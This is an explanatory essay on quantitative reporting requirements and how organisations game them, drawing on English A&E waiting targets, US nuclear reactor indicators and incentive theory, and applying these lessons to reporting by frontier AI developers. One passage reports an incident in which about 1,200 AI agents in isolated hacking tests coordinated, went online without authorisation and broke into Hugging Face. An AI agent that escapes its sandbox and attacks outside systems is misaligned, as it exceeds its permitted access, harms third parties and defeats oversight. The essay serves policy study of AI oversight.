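# Small sets of quantitative metrics as binding reporting requirements, and how they are gamed

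## What a binding metric requirement is

A binding metric requirement is a legal rule that obliges an organisation to calculate certain numbers about itself in a prescribed way and report them to a public authority. For example, banks report capital ratios, factories report emissions, and employers report injuries. The authority wants to know about something it cannot easily observe, such as whether a bank would survive a bad year, so it asks for a *metric*, a number that is calculated by a stated rule and usually changes with the thing it represents.

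English hospitals are a useful example because almost all of their reporting system is public. Every month they report how many patients came to the emergency department, called A&E (accident and emergency) in Britain, and how many of them stayed more than four hours. These two counts give the share of patients commonly described as "seen within four hours". The phrase is slightly inaccurate because the time is measured until the patient leaves the department, not until a doctor sees them.

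### From the aim to the consequence

The aim is for people who arrive ill or injured to get proper care without a dangerous wait. Nobody can observe that directly every month in every hospital, so time in the department is used as a proxy, measured by the share of patients who leave within four hours. A hospital could treat everyone badly in three hours and still score 100%. A patient who leaves after four hours and five minutes also counts the same as one who leaves after fourteen hours, and very long stays are common. According to NHS Providers, the association of the public trusts that run English health services, 164,880 patients waited more than twelve hours from arrival in October 2025. The four-hour share would have been the same if all of them had left after five hours.

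The metric then has to be defined in writing. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, does this in about fifteen pages in its *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2020), and much of the document covers when the clock starts and stops. The clock starts when the patient arrives. For an ambulance patient, it starts when the crew hands over or fifteen minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier, so a queue of ambulances outside can delay the start by at most fifteen minutes. It stops when the patient leaves the department on admission, transfer or discharge. A stay counts as a breach from 04:00:01, one second past the four-hour limit.

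The clock on an emergency waiting time stops when the patient gets a bed in a ward, but not when they are put on a trolley in a corridor. The minimum criteria for a ward include toilets and washing facilities, no public thoroughfare through the area, somewhere secure for belongings, hot meals, and enough room between the beds for visitors to sit. Requirements such as hot meals are presumably in the definition because a hospital could otherwise stop the clock by moving patients a short distance to another space.

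Even a definition this careful leaves trusts some choice over what counts. If staff direct a patient to the same-day emergency care unit on arrival, the visit does not count as an A&E attendance. If they run some tests first and then send the patient to the same unit, it does. The choice of which departments to include matters more. Minor injury units and similar departments have in the past nearly always met the four-hour limit, as NHS England's *A&E (Type 1) 4-Hour Performance* notes, while major departments have not. If a hypothetical trust's major department handles 10,000 patients in a month, 7,000 of them within four hours, its share is 70%. If the trust also counts 6,000 patients from a minor unit next door, 5,940 of them within four hours, the share rises to 12,940 out of 16,000, or about 81%, though no patient has left any sooner. The definitions allow a trust to record visits at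 a minor unit that an independent company runs on the same site, provided the parties agree and only one of them reports the activity.

Small differences in wording can also produce very different totals. In the same month that 164,880 NHS patients waited over twelve hours from arrival, NHS Providers gives a figure of 54,310 who waited at least twelve hours from the *decision to admit*. The second figure is smaller because it leaves out everyone who went home, and its clock starts only once a clinician has recorded the decision and finished any treatment that has to happen in A&E. Both figures are true, so a minister who wanted to reassure the public could cite the smaller one.

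Staff then have to collect the data. The triage clinician or the receptionist records the arrival time, depending on who sees the patient first. When a patient gives up and leaves, staff enter the time at which they notice the absence, so the record can overstate how long the patient waited. Most such mistakes are innocent. But the person who enters the departure time works for the organisation that will be judged on it, which is a weakness of any self-reporting system.

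Hospitals add up their counts and submit the totals through a central return, described in NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2025* (2025), and NHS England publishes the results by provider. The Office for Statistics Regulation gave these statistics accredited status in July 2025, which provides some assurance but does not certify each departure time a nurse entered. A regulator also cannot tell from two counts whether patients left at a steady rate or in a rush during the last ten minutes before the limit.

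A hospital might also report nothing. Under the scoring method in NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, a trust that submits no data for a metric gets a zero, and the metric then drops out of its overall score. Taken alone, that rule would give a trust with terrible waits a reason not to report them, so another rule has to penalise missing data.

The last element is the consequence. According to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* update for the third quarter of 2025/26, the four-hour target was 78%, and 12 fewer acute trusts (those that run general hospitals) met it than in the quarter before. The result on each metric feeds into an average score from 1.00 (best) to 4.00 (worst), which helps to decide a trust's place in a public league table and which of four segments it falls into. The framework as a whole guides how much support or intervention the trust gets. A consequence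 can fall unfairly on an organisation, for instance because its patients are sicker. NHS England guards against one version of this by leaving some mental health and community trusts out of the four-hour scoring, because they see milder cases. Even a deserved consequence can be heavy enough that managers start trying to improve the reported figure rather than the service.

### Sets, thresholds and duties

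The 78% mark is a *threshold*, a value of a metric at which legal treatment changes. In the hospital case the treatment is administrative, but the incentive is of the same kind. Regulators seldom rely on one metric, and the metrics they require together form a *metric set*. These sets tend to grow. Patient Safety Learning reported that the set for acute trusts went from 23 metrics to 35 in a single revision, although NHS England described the new framework as "simpler".

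A *reporting duty* is a legal obligation to submit stated information, with a penalty for omission or falsehood. The regulator decides separately whether a bad value also has consequences. Under a *report-only duty*, the organisation must report truthfully and on time, but the value triggers no automatic consequence. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26* includes something close to this. It separates a focused group of scored metrics from a longer list of "contextual" ones, on matters such as prevention and health inequalities. Hospital boards see the contextual figures and NHS England considers them when it decides how to respond, but they do not count towards the score. This puts less pressure on trusts, though a trust that knows NHS England will look at a figure still has some reason to want it to look good.

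### Gaming, falsification and honest error

A hospital's four-hour share can rise from 70% to 78% over a year for several reasons, and the regulator receives the same 78% in every case. The hospital may have hired doctors and freed up beds, so that patients get care sooner. It may have added the figures of the minor unit next door to its own. A new computer system may log departures a few minutes earlier than the old one did. Or a manager may have gone through the records at the end of each shift and changed waits of 04:20 to 03:58.

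*Gaming* means improving a reported metric without a matching improvement in what it stands for. The minor-unit manoeuvre is gaming, though it is within the rules. *Falsification* is gaming by submitting data known to be untrue, as in the case of the manager with the edited timestamps. The new computer system is an example of neither, because nobody was trying to improve the metric. Unlike gaming, honest measurement error should not consistently favour the reporter. A patient who slips out unnoticed, for example, makes the hospital look worse than it is. If all of a hospital's errors make it look better, an auditor has grounds for suspicion.

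Changes of definition can also make figures misleading. According to its *Monthly AE Report May 17* (2017), NHS England widened its measure of waits after a decision to admit to include patients bound for another provider, for data from December 2015 onwards. Anyone comparing figures from before and after that change might see a deterioration caused only by the new definition.

Gaming and improvement are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Some patients need more than four hours of observation before a doctor can decide what to do next. NHS England asks hospitals to move these patients to a dedicated observation ward for their comfort, and if the ward meets the criteria, the clock stops. A patient who moves from a plastic chair to a bed with a hot meal is better off, and the hospital avoids a breach, but the patient is no closer to a diagnosis. Whether this is gaming depends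 on whether the metric was meant to stand for comfort or prompt treatment. A regulator that never decided which will have trouble accusing a hospital of gaming.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The suspicion that metrics become less reliable when people are under pressure to meet them has three famous formulations, all from the last quarter of the twentieth century. People mistakenly quote them interchangeably.

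Charles Goodhart, a British economist, presented his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which are measures of the total money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to national income, hoping to control inflation by controlling that aggregate. The relationships then broke down, and according to a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. In *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, Goodhart (2006) repeats the law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

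This is a claim about a correlation. Among hospitals that nobody is judging on their waits, short waits may well go with plentiful staff and free beds. A regulator that notices this and demands short waits may get them without any increase in staff or beds, even if no hospital lies. The same first-person account adds that an authority that has set a target wants to announce success, so it may tolerate manipulation that it can plainly see.

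Also in the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the likelier it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of police clearance rates (the proportion of crimes solved) shows both kinds of damage. Officers under pressure failed to record complaints that they had not solved, which made the rate inaccurate. They also made bargains that distorted sentencing, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. A regulator that relies on such a metric can therefore cause harm as well as be misinformed.

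The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in her paper on the audit of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was adapting the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had credited the idea to Goodhart. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her paper also says that audit "jeopardizes the life it audits", which goes further than the slogan and is closer to Campbell.

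Strathern's slogan is the strongest of the three and probably the least accurate. Taken literally, it means that a measure fails as soon as it becomes a target, in which case there would be little point in designing metric sets carefully. Goodhart wrote only that regularities *tend* to collapse, and Campbell described a sliding scale, on which heavier use brings heavier corruption. Campbell thought the census and the cost-of-living index were relatively immune to distortion and wanted researchers to find out why. He also remarked that the public had little trust in Chicago's elaborately protected vote counts but a good deal in its census, which had few protections, because until recently hardly any decision had depended on the census. If he was right about the sliding scale, a regulator can get a less distorted number by attaching fewer consequences to it, which is the main argument for report-only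 duties.

None of this rested on strong evidence when it was first proposed. Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and Goodhart, in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, called his law "a throwaway line in a speech". They identified a danger but left others to work out how large it is and under what conditions.

### Why governments want numbers from AI developers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. Statutes identify these companies by revenue and *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

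Much of what a frontier AI developer does is hidden from the public, whereas patients, their relatives and the local paper notice when a hospital is failing. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside can, increasingly for *AI research automation*, which means using AI to develop further AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could speed up AI progress dramatically, and that much of the data needed to tell whether it is happening will exist only inside the companies. The group includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the concern does not come only from outsiders.

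They also discuss an incident from July 2026 that shows what can happen before any release. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) on internal tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had misbehaved only within OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might not have found out.

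Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports. These could include the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and how research spending is divided between people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI systems as researchers. They find that existing mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators a company must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but unevenly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems complete 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

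That 26% raises all the same difficulties as the four-hour share. Someone has to define what counts as one piece of work, and how much a human engineer may intervene before the supervision stops being high-level, as exactly as NHS England defines a ward. The people who keep the records also work for the company that the figure describes. If a law attached heavy obligations at 50%, a developer might respond by automating more cautiously, which could be just what the government wanted. It might instead have an engineer glance at each result and log the work as closely supervised, and the reported figure could be the same. Odd figures are also harder to spot because there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare, whereas NHS England can compare well over a hundred acute trusts.

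The question is whether a regulator can learn from a few reported numbers without changing behaviour for the worse. Hospitals, banks, factories and schools have been testing versions of this for decades, mostly unintentionally.

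## How regulators choose a small set of metrics

To choose metrics, a regulator lists the outcomes it cares about, gathers candidate metrics that might represent them, scores the candidates, drops those that duplicate one another, tests the rest on past data, and decides at which values it will act. Most of the argument is over the scoring, which uses five criteria, and hardly any candidate does well on all of them. A good metric changes with the outcome it represents (validity), and changes early and far enough to be useful (sensitivity to change). It is also cheap to collect, means the same thing at every organisation (comparability), and is hard to improve without performing better.

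The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, went through these steps in the late 1990s. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that many people saw the earlier rating system as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. Its replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, started in April 2000 and is still in use. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the reasons for each indicator and for several that the agency rejected.

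### From safety aims to seventeen indicators

The NRC began with four goals: few events that could lead to a reactor accident, no significant radiation exposures, no increase in releases above the legal limits, and no serious breakdown in security. They appear in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), the manual that plants follow when they report. The manual comes from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), so the regulated companies draft the definitions, although the NRC has to agree to them.

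The NRC derived seven areas, which it calls *cornerstones*, from the goals. The first three, in the order an accident would unfold, are preventing the events that start one, making sure the emergency equipment works, and keeping the barriers around the fuel intact. Each cornerstone has at least one indicator, which is green until it crosses a threshold and turns white, yellow or red.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
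|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | above 3 | above 6 | above 25 |
| | Unplanned power changes per 7,000 hours | above 6 | none | none |
| | Unplanned shutdowns with complications | above 1 | none | none |
| Mitigating systems | Safety system failures | above 5 or 6, by reactor type | none | none |
| | Reliability index for five safety systems (added yearly risk of core damage) | above 1 in 1,000,000 | above 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
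| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity in the coolant, as a share of the limit | above 50% | above 100% | none |
| | Coolant leakage, as a share of the limit | above 50% | above 100% | none |
| Emergency preparedness | Success rate in drills | below 90% | below 70% | none |
| | Key staff who took part in drills | below 80% | below 60% | none |
| | Long outages of emergency facilities | 1 or more | 3 or more | none |
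| Worker radiation safety | Lapses in exposure control | above 2 | above 5 | none |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above specified doses | above 1 | above 3 | none |
| Security | One indicator, with unpublished results | | | |

The reliability index counts separately for each of its five systems, which brings the total to 17.

An indicator had to be objectively measurable, allow a threshold tied to risk, give a reasonable sample of the area it covered, be valid and verifiable, encourage appropriate action by the plant and the NRC, and leave time to fix a problem before it became dangerous. The criteria did not include cost, though for the barrier indicators the NRC chose data that plants already had to collect. They also did not explicitly mention ease of manipulation, and the closest criterion was the requirement to encourage appropriate action.

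Regulators rejected several indicators under these criteria. They rejected containment leakage partly because the figures were not comparable across plants. Some plants recorded the leakage they found, while others recorded only what remained after repairs. A count of training was not a valid measure, because people can attend training without learning anything. An indicator of how often safety systems switched on overlapped with other indicators. A stricter threshold would have flagged five plants in the test data, but other indicators had already flagged all five.

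The NRC thought most about gaming when it designed the drill indicators. It first planned three success rates, for classifying an emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending protective action. A typical plant would have only about 60 chances a year to do any of these, too few to split three ways, so the NRC merged them into one rate. It then noticed that a plant could coach a single team in rehearsals and enter that team every year. The participation indicator makes this harder, because a drill counts towards participation only if its results also count towards the success rate. The two indicators form a *paired metric*, in which gaming the first number would worsen or expose the second.

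Plants could also raise a poor success rate by running extra drills. The NRC discussed capping the number of drills that counted, then decided that it wanted more practice anyway. It could settle the question because it had already worked out its aim.

### Past data and thresholds

The NRC tested its reactor indicators on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already sorted into superior, average, declining and watch-list groups. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were weak at distinguishing the plants in between. Some of the poor plants had design problems that no valid indicator captured, and the NRC left those to its inspectors. In a separate test, the indicator for radioactive releases flagged only 4 of the 11 plants with poor reputations and none of the 6 with good reputations.

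The validation was somewhat circular, because the NRC wanted to move away from subjective ratings but tested the new indicators by how well they agreed with its managers' old opinions. It is not obvious what else it could have used, since serious reactor accidents are too rare to test against.

To set the threshold between green and white, the NRC usually took each plant's worst recorded value and picked a round number that left about 95% of plants in the green. It preferred this to the mean plus two standard deviations, because a few plants with very poor results would raise both the mean and the standard deviation, loosening the standard for everyone. For two indicators, it still used the mean plus one standard deviation. Both methods require many plants or companies to compare. The NRC had years of records from about a hundred reactors, but no regulator of frontier AI developers will have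 comparable data.

The NRC used risk models to set the yellow and red lines where the models were useful. For shutdowns, analysts raised the rate in models of sample plants. They set the yellow line where the estimated frequency of core damage rose by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the red line where it rose by 1 in 10,000. The red line came out at 25 shutdowns, or about one every twelve days of operation. For some other indicators, even large changes hardly affected the modelled risk, so the NRC used existing legal limits or professional judgement instead.

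A threshold can look more scientific than it is. For the drill success rate, the NRC went through old inspection reports, counted every task that inspectors had not criticised as a success, and arrived at 96%. It then took the square root of that percentage, about 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, subtracted it, and rounded up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use" of the concept, and it is not. With 120 independent chances over two years, the standard deviation would be just under two points. Failures probably cluster within a drill, so the true figure is larger, but nobody calculated it. The 90% threshold is therefore a judgement, though it may still be a sensible one, and the experts who reviewed it thought it was.

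### One indicator worked through

A *scram* is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, and a reactor is *critical* while it sustains a chain reaction. The indicator uses the last four quarters:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams while critical} \times 7{,}000}{\text{hours critical}}$$

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A plant with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 2.6 and stays green. With three scrams in 6,000 hours, it scores 3.5 and turns white. The Callaway plant in Missouri turned white after it had three unplanned scrams in the last three quarters of 2020 and unusually few critical hours. GlobalSpec reported that the NRC moved it up a category of oversight. Dividing by hours is fair to plants that run a lot, but a long shutdown for careful repairs can turn a green plant white.

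The formula counts manual scrams as well as automatic ones, and some in the industry worried that an operator who sees something wrong might hesitate to shut the reactor down because of the quarterly indicator. The NRC (2002) ran a six-month pilot of a replacement and concluded that it would probably miss some scrams and that fixing it would complicate the reporting. The NRC judged these problems worse than the incentive to avoid manual scrams, and kept the original formula.

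The indicator for unplanned power changes counts only increases or reductions of more than 20% of full power that begin within 72 hours of finding a fault. A plant can therefore avoid reporting a change by delaying it past 72 hours, if it can do so safely.

### Colours, consequences and checks

Green means that the plant manages its own corrections under the ordinary inspection programme. White may lead to additional inspection and follow-up. Yellow requires specific NRC action. Red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin, though some margin remains. The NRC combines these colours with those of its inspectors' findings in an "action matrix" of five categories, and does not allow a reactor in the last category to operate.

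Despite these consequences, submission is technically voluntary. The NRC set up the system through a notice titled "Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data", and every operating plant sent in its first figures on April 21, 2000. But federal regulations require the information plants give the NRC to be complete and accurate. A plant that refused to take part would presumably get more inspectors instead.

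Plants submit their figures by the 21st day after each quarter ends. The NRC first allowed 14 days but extended the period after plants said in a pilot that they needed longer to get the data right. Inspectors then check samples of the figures under a verification procedure. At least two NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant, so a reactor shutdown would be hard to hide from them.

### Almost everything is green

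For 2022, 87 of 93 reactors were in the best category, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*. The other six each had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. Even if all those items were white indicators, at most 12 of roughly 1,600 indicator values were not green, which means more than 99% were green.

The NRC takes this as good news. According to King, the average number of non-green indicators per year fell by 86% from 2000–2014 to 2015–2024. The average number of scrams since 2020 is about half the average for the first five years, and events that the NRC classes as accident precursors fell by about 60%.

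When scrams halve, the number of plants that reach a threshold can fall by much more than half, so the 86% fall could have happened without gaming, though this doesn't rule gaming out. Suppose that scrams arrive at random, and that a plant running all year needs four to turn white. At an average of one scram a year, about 1.9% of plants would reach four. At an average of half a scram, about 0.18% would, which is a 91% fall in the number of white plants.

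The same arithmetic makes the indicator less useful, because a threshold that plants almost never exceed cannot separate good plants from middling ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the green threshold was set when about 95% of reactors met it. The threshold for scrams is still 3.

A small set of metrics can also fail to flag a plant with serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's indicators were green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid, and the leakage indicator covers only leakage the plant has identified.

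Critics therefore object to treating a green record as a reason to inspect less. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). In the same article, Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, pointed to the self-inspections that overlooked safety problems at Fukushima.

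### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now inspecting less. In July 2025 it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each inspection instead of the average. A 2024 law and a May 2025 executive order had both pushed it to reduce the burden on plants. Its staff had first planned to write new indicators with wider coverage, and then cut only the inspections those indicators made unnecessary. King writes that the staff dropped the new indicators after the industry told them the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. The staff still went ahead with the cuts to inspection.

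King's proposal reduced routine inspection from 2,018 to 1,245 hours per site per year, or 38%. It also abolished the separate procedure for verifying indicators and moved its main checks into other inspections, some of which took place only every two years. The reasoning was that verification had found very few problems, very few of which would have changed a plant's standing. But plants made few errors while they knew that inspectors would check, which is poor evidence of what they will do when inspectors check less.

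The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with changes set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). They kept a team inspection of how plants correct their own problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made it smaller and less frequent. They also changed a new engineering inspection from every year to every three years. The NRC says in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* that none of this will compromise its oversight. King's own list of drawbacks includes missing latent problems and detecting declining safety later. The staff aim to finish reviewing the effects by December 2028.

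The data for that review will need careful interpretation, because the NRC also raised the threshold for writing up minor problems. The number of published findings should therefore fall even if nothing changes at the plants.

The number of indicators may shrink too. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, proposes on NEI's behalf to drop "scrams with complications" because every such scram already counts in the main scram indicator, every scram already gets an inspection, and half of the eight formal queries about indicators since 2022 concerned this one. The last point is a fair complaint about the work this indicator creates. The overlap argument is less convincing, because the total doesn't show how serious the scrams were, and two in which the emergency equipment malfunctioned are worse than three in which everything worked. When the NRC tested the indicator on past scrams,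 it identified every one that the agency had treated as a significant event and had enough information to judge. But inspectors will learn all this anyway if they do look closely at each scram, so the case for dropping the indicator depends on keeping the inspections.

### Fifteen vital signs

By the 2010s, American government programmes, insurers and accreditation bodies were asking hospitals and doctors for many hundreds of different measures. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, convened a committee to find a core set, and its report *Vital Signs* (2015) proposed 15 measures covering health, quality of care, cost and public engagement. The committee judged each candidate on criteria such as importance to health, technical soundness and whether ordinary people could understand it. The set as a whole also had to be small but representative.

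To get down to 15 measures, the committee chose broad topics and named the single best available measure for each. Hospital-acquired infections represented patient safety, which leaves out misdiagnosis and surgery on the wrong body part. The teenage pregnancy rate represented unintended pregnancy, which leaves out unintended pregnancies among adults. The high-school graduation rate represented healthy communities. These choices are reasonable for tracking how a country is doing, but they would be riskier as targets, because a hospital could improve its patient safety score by moving staff from preventing medication errors to preventing infections.

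The committee added a longer list of related measures to its core set of 15, for people who needed more detail. It had no power to make other organizations withdraw their own measures, so a hospital that adopted the core set might have ended up with more to report.

### Public Service Agreements

The British government tried to reduce the number of targets it used to control its departments. Public Service Agreements, introduced in 1998, recorded what each department promised the Treasury in return for its budget. The first round contained several hundred targets (counts differ). The number fell to about 160 in 2000, 130 in 2002 and 110 in 2004, and the 2007 round had 30 agreements. The four-hour limit on A&E waits was among the 2002 targets. A new government abolished the system in 2010.

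Departments and the Treasury negotiated these targets at each spending review, without scoring candidates against past data. The cuts were a response to complaints that departments had so many priorities that they effectively had none. The falling totals don't show clearly what the cuts removed. The 30 agreements of 2007 were broad aims, many of them shared between departments, with about 150 indicators underneath, and departments also kept their own separate objectives. Counted by indicators, this last round was about as large as the one in 2000.

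### Few or many

A small set of metrics is easy to collect and remember. Each extra metric covers a little more, but it also needs a definition, a data system and somebody to check it, and it adds false alarms. If each metric independently had a 5% chance of flagging a normal organisation, 5 metrics would flag 23% of normal organisations at least once. The NRC's 17 metrics would flag 58%, and the 35 that NHS England uses for acute hospitals would flag 83%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a regulator with a long list will either spend its time on meaningless flags or learn to ignore them.

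Combining many metrics into one score avoids the flags that separate metrics would raise, but it also hides changes in the individual metrics. For example, a plant's reliability index can stay level while one pump gets worse and another gets better.

Whatever a small set of metrics leaves out has to be covered some other way. The Institute of Medicine put it in a second list, and the Treasury moved it down a level. The NRC, which says plainly that its indicators were never meant to cover everything, assigned the rest to inspectors. Its 17 indicators were tolerable as a summary because inspectors also spent about 2,000 hours a year at each site examining what the indicators missed.

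## Why pressure on a few numbers changes behaviour

Managers at a nuclear plant know that inspectors may look at anything on the site, so neglecting whatever the indicators leave out is risky. Most organisations that report metrics face far less inspection. They benefit visibly from time spent on what the regulator measures, but may not from time spent on anything else. Economists worked out many of the consequences in the early 1990s, while trying to explain why employers so rarely pay people by results.

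### Rewarding one task out of two

In economics, the *principal* is whoever wants work done, and the *agent* is whoever does it. Older models usually gave the agent a single task. In those models, the main drawback of paying by results was that the agent's income depended partly on luck. This drawback was too small to explain why fixed wages are so common.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills reasonably well, but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores gives the teacher a reason to move time from creative thinking to the tested skills. The teacher may therefore work harder and still teach less of what the tests omit. Similarly, a factory worker paid a fixed sum per item has a reason to rush at the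 expense of quality. If the employer checks quality carefully, the worker may wear out the shared machines instead.

The best reward for the measured task depends on how the two tasks interact. When the metric has no measurement error, and the agent would do at least some of the unmeasured task anyway, the reward per unit is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the principal of a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how quickly one task gets harder as the agent does more of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If the tasks don't affect each other, $C_{12}$ is zero and the principal should pay the full benefit $B_1$. If doing one makes the other easier, the reward should be higher. If they compete for the agent's time, the reward should be lower, and can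 be zero or negative. A more accurate metric doesn't remove this problem, since the formula already assumes a perfect one.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's care or helpfulness. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the builder can move attention freely between the two, the best contract is a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's attention away from care. The proof assumes that the builder does some work without a bonus, because people enjoy working up to a point. For a regulator, the equivalent assumption is that a company would do a fair amount of safety work without any metric. Someone who doubts this will worry less about metrics distorting the company's efforts, because there is less unmeasured work to lose.

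In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) predicts that employers will typically not use explicit performance contracts for complex jobs. Regulators often do the opposite. For example, running a hospital is extremely complex, yet NHS England scores hospitals on dozens of metrics.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A bonus for the measured tasks then gives the second person no reason to neglect the unmeasured ones. This works less well when the incentive applies to a whole company, because even with separate teams, the company can move staff from the unmeasured work to the measured work.

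### A metric that rewards the wrong days

Even with a single task, a metric can misdirect effort. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) found that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's real objective generally give the agent the wrong incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. He also found that the loss depends on how the metric relates to the objective. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, the agent makes an effort in the wrong circumstances.

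Suppose a regulator counts the safety tests that an AI developer runs. A day spent testing a minor update to a model might add fifty tests to the count and find nothing, while a day spent testing a major change might add five and find a dangerous fault. Over the years, the numbers of tests and faults found could still rise and fall together, because a busy developer does more of both kinds of testing. But the developer knows which kind of change it is testing and the regulator doesn't, so pressure to raise the count moves effort towards minor updates.

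This limits what a regulator can learn by testing a metric on past data, as the NRC did. The regulator also needs to know whether the easiest ways of raising the metric improve the outcome.

### Six units of effort

A small example puts the two problems together. A developer has 6 units of effort to divide between safety work that the regulator measures ($a$), safety work that it doesn't measure ($b$), and gaming ($g$). The reported metric is $a + kg$, where $k$ is how well gaming pays, in points on the metric per unit of effort. The developer chooses the split that maximises

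$$3(a+b) + \beta(a+kg) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2+g^2)$$

The first term means that the developer values each unit of real safety work at 3, whether or not anyone measures it. The second is the reward for a better metric, and $\beta$ is the amount of pressure. The last term is the effort required, and each activity gets harder the more of it the developer does.

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ | Metric | Real safety work |
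|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure ($\beta=0$) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Pressure, gaming pays ($\beta=1.5$, $k=1$) | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Pressure, gaming pays badly ($\beta=1.5$, $k\le\frac12$) | 3.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 6 |
| Heavy pressure ($\beta=4.5$, $k=1$) | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Equal reward for $b$ ($\beta=1.5$, $k=1$) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6, with $b$ included | 6 |
| No limit on effort ($\beta=1.5$, $k=1$) | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

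With moderate pressure and $k=1$, the metric rises by a third while real safety work falls from 6 to 5.5. The developer settles on this split because moving effort no longer helps. One more unit of measured work would bring a net gain of about 3 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 1, and the net gain is also 1 for unmeasured work (3 − 2) and for gaming (1.5 − 0.5). Under heavy pressure, the metric doubles and the unmeasured work disappears.

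If $k$ is ½ or less, the developer doesn't game the metric. After it shifts some effort from $b$ to $a$, the last unit of effort on either gains it 0.75, and the first unit of gaming would gain it $1.5k$, which is no more than that. The shift alone still raises the metric by a quarter, though the total amount of safety work doesn't increase. Whether this does harm depends on whether the two kinds of work can replace each other. If the unmeasured work finds the faults that the measured work fixes, cutting it to 2.25 could be harmful.

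Companies gain more from gaming some metrics than others. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whether authorities should reveal how their decision-making algorithms work. People can game a rule only if they can change the characteristics it uses easily enough. The paper concludes that an authority can usually disclose a good deal about its rules safely. That seems right about gaming when a metric has a low $k$, but companies would still learn from the disclosure which work they can neglect.

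Rewarding $b$ as much as $a$ restores the original split, because the developer no longer gains by moving effort between them. This works for $k$ up to 1, above which the developer starts gaming again. The regulator must also measure $b$, which it presumably cannot do, since it would otherwise be measuring it already. If it cannot, it can only protect $b$ by reducing $\beta$.

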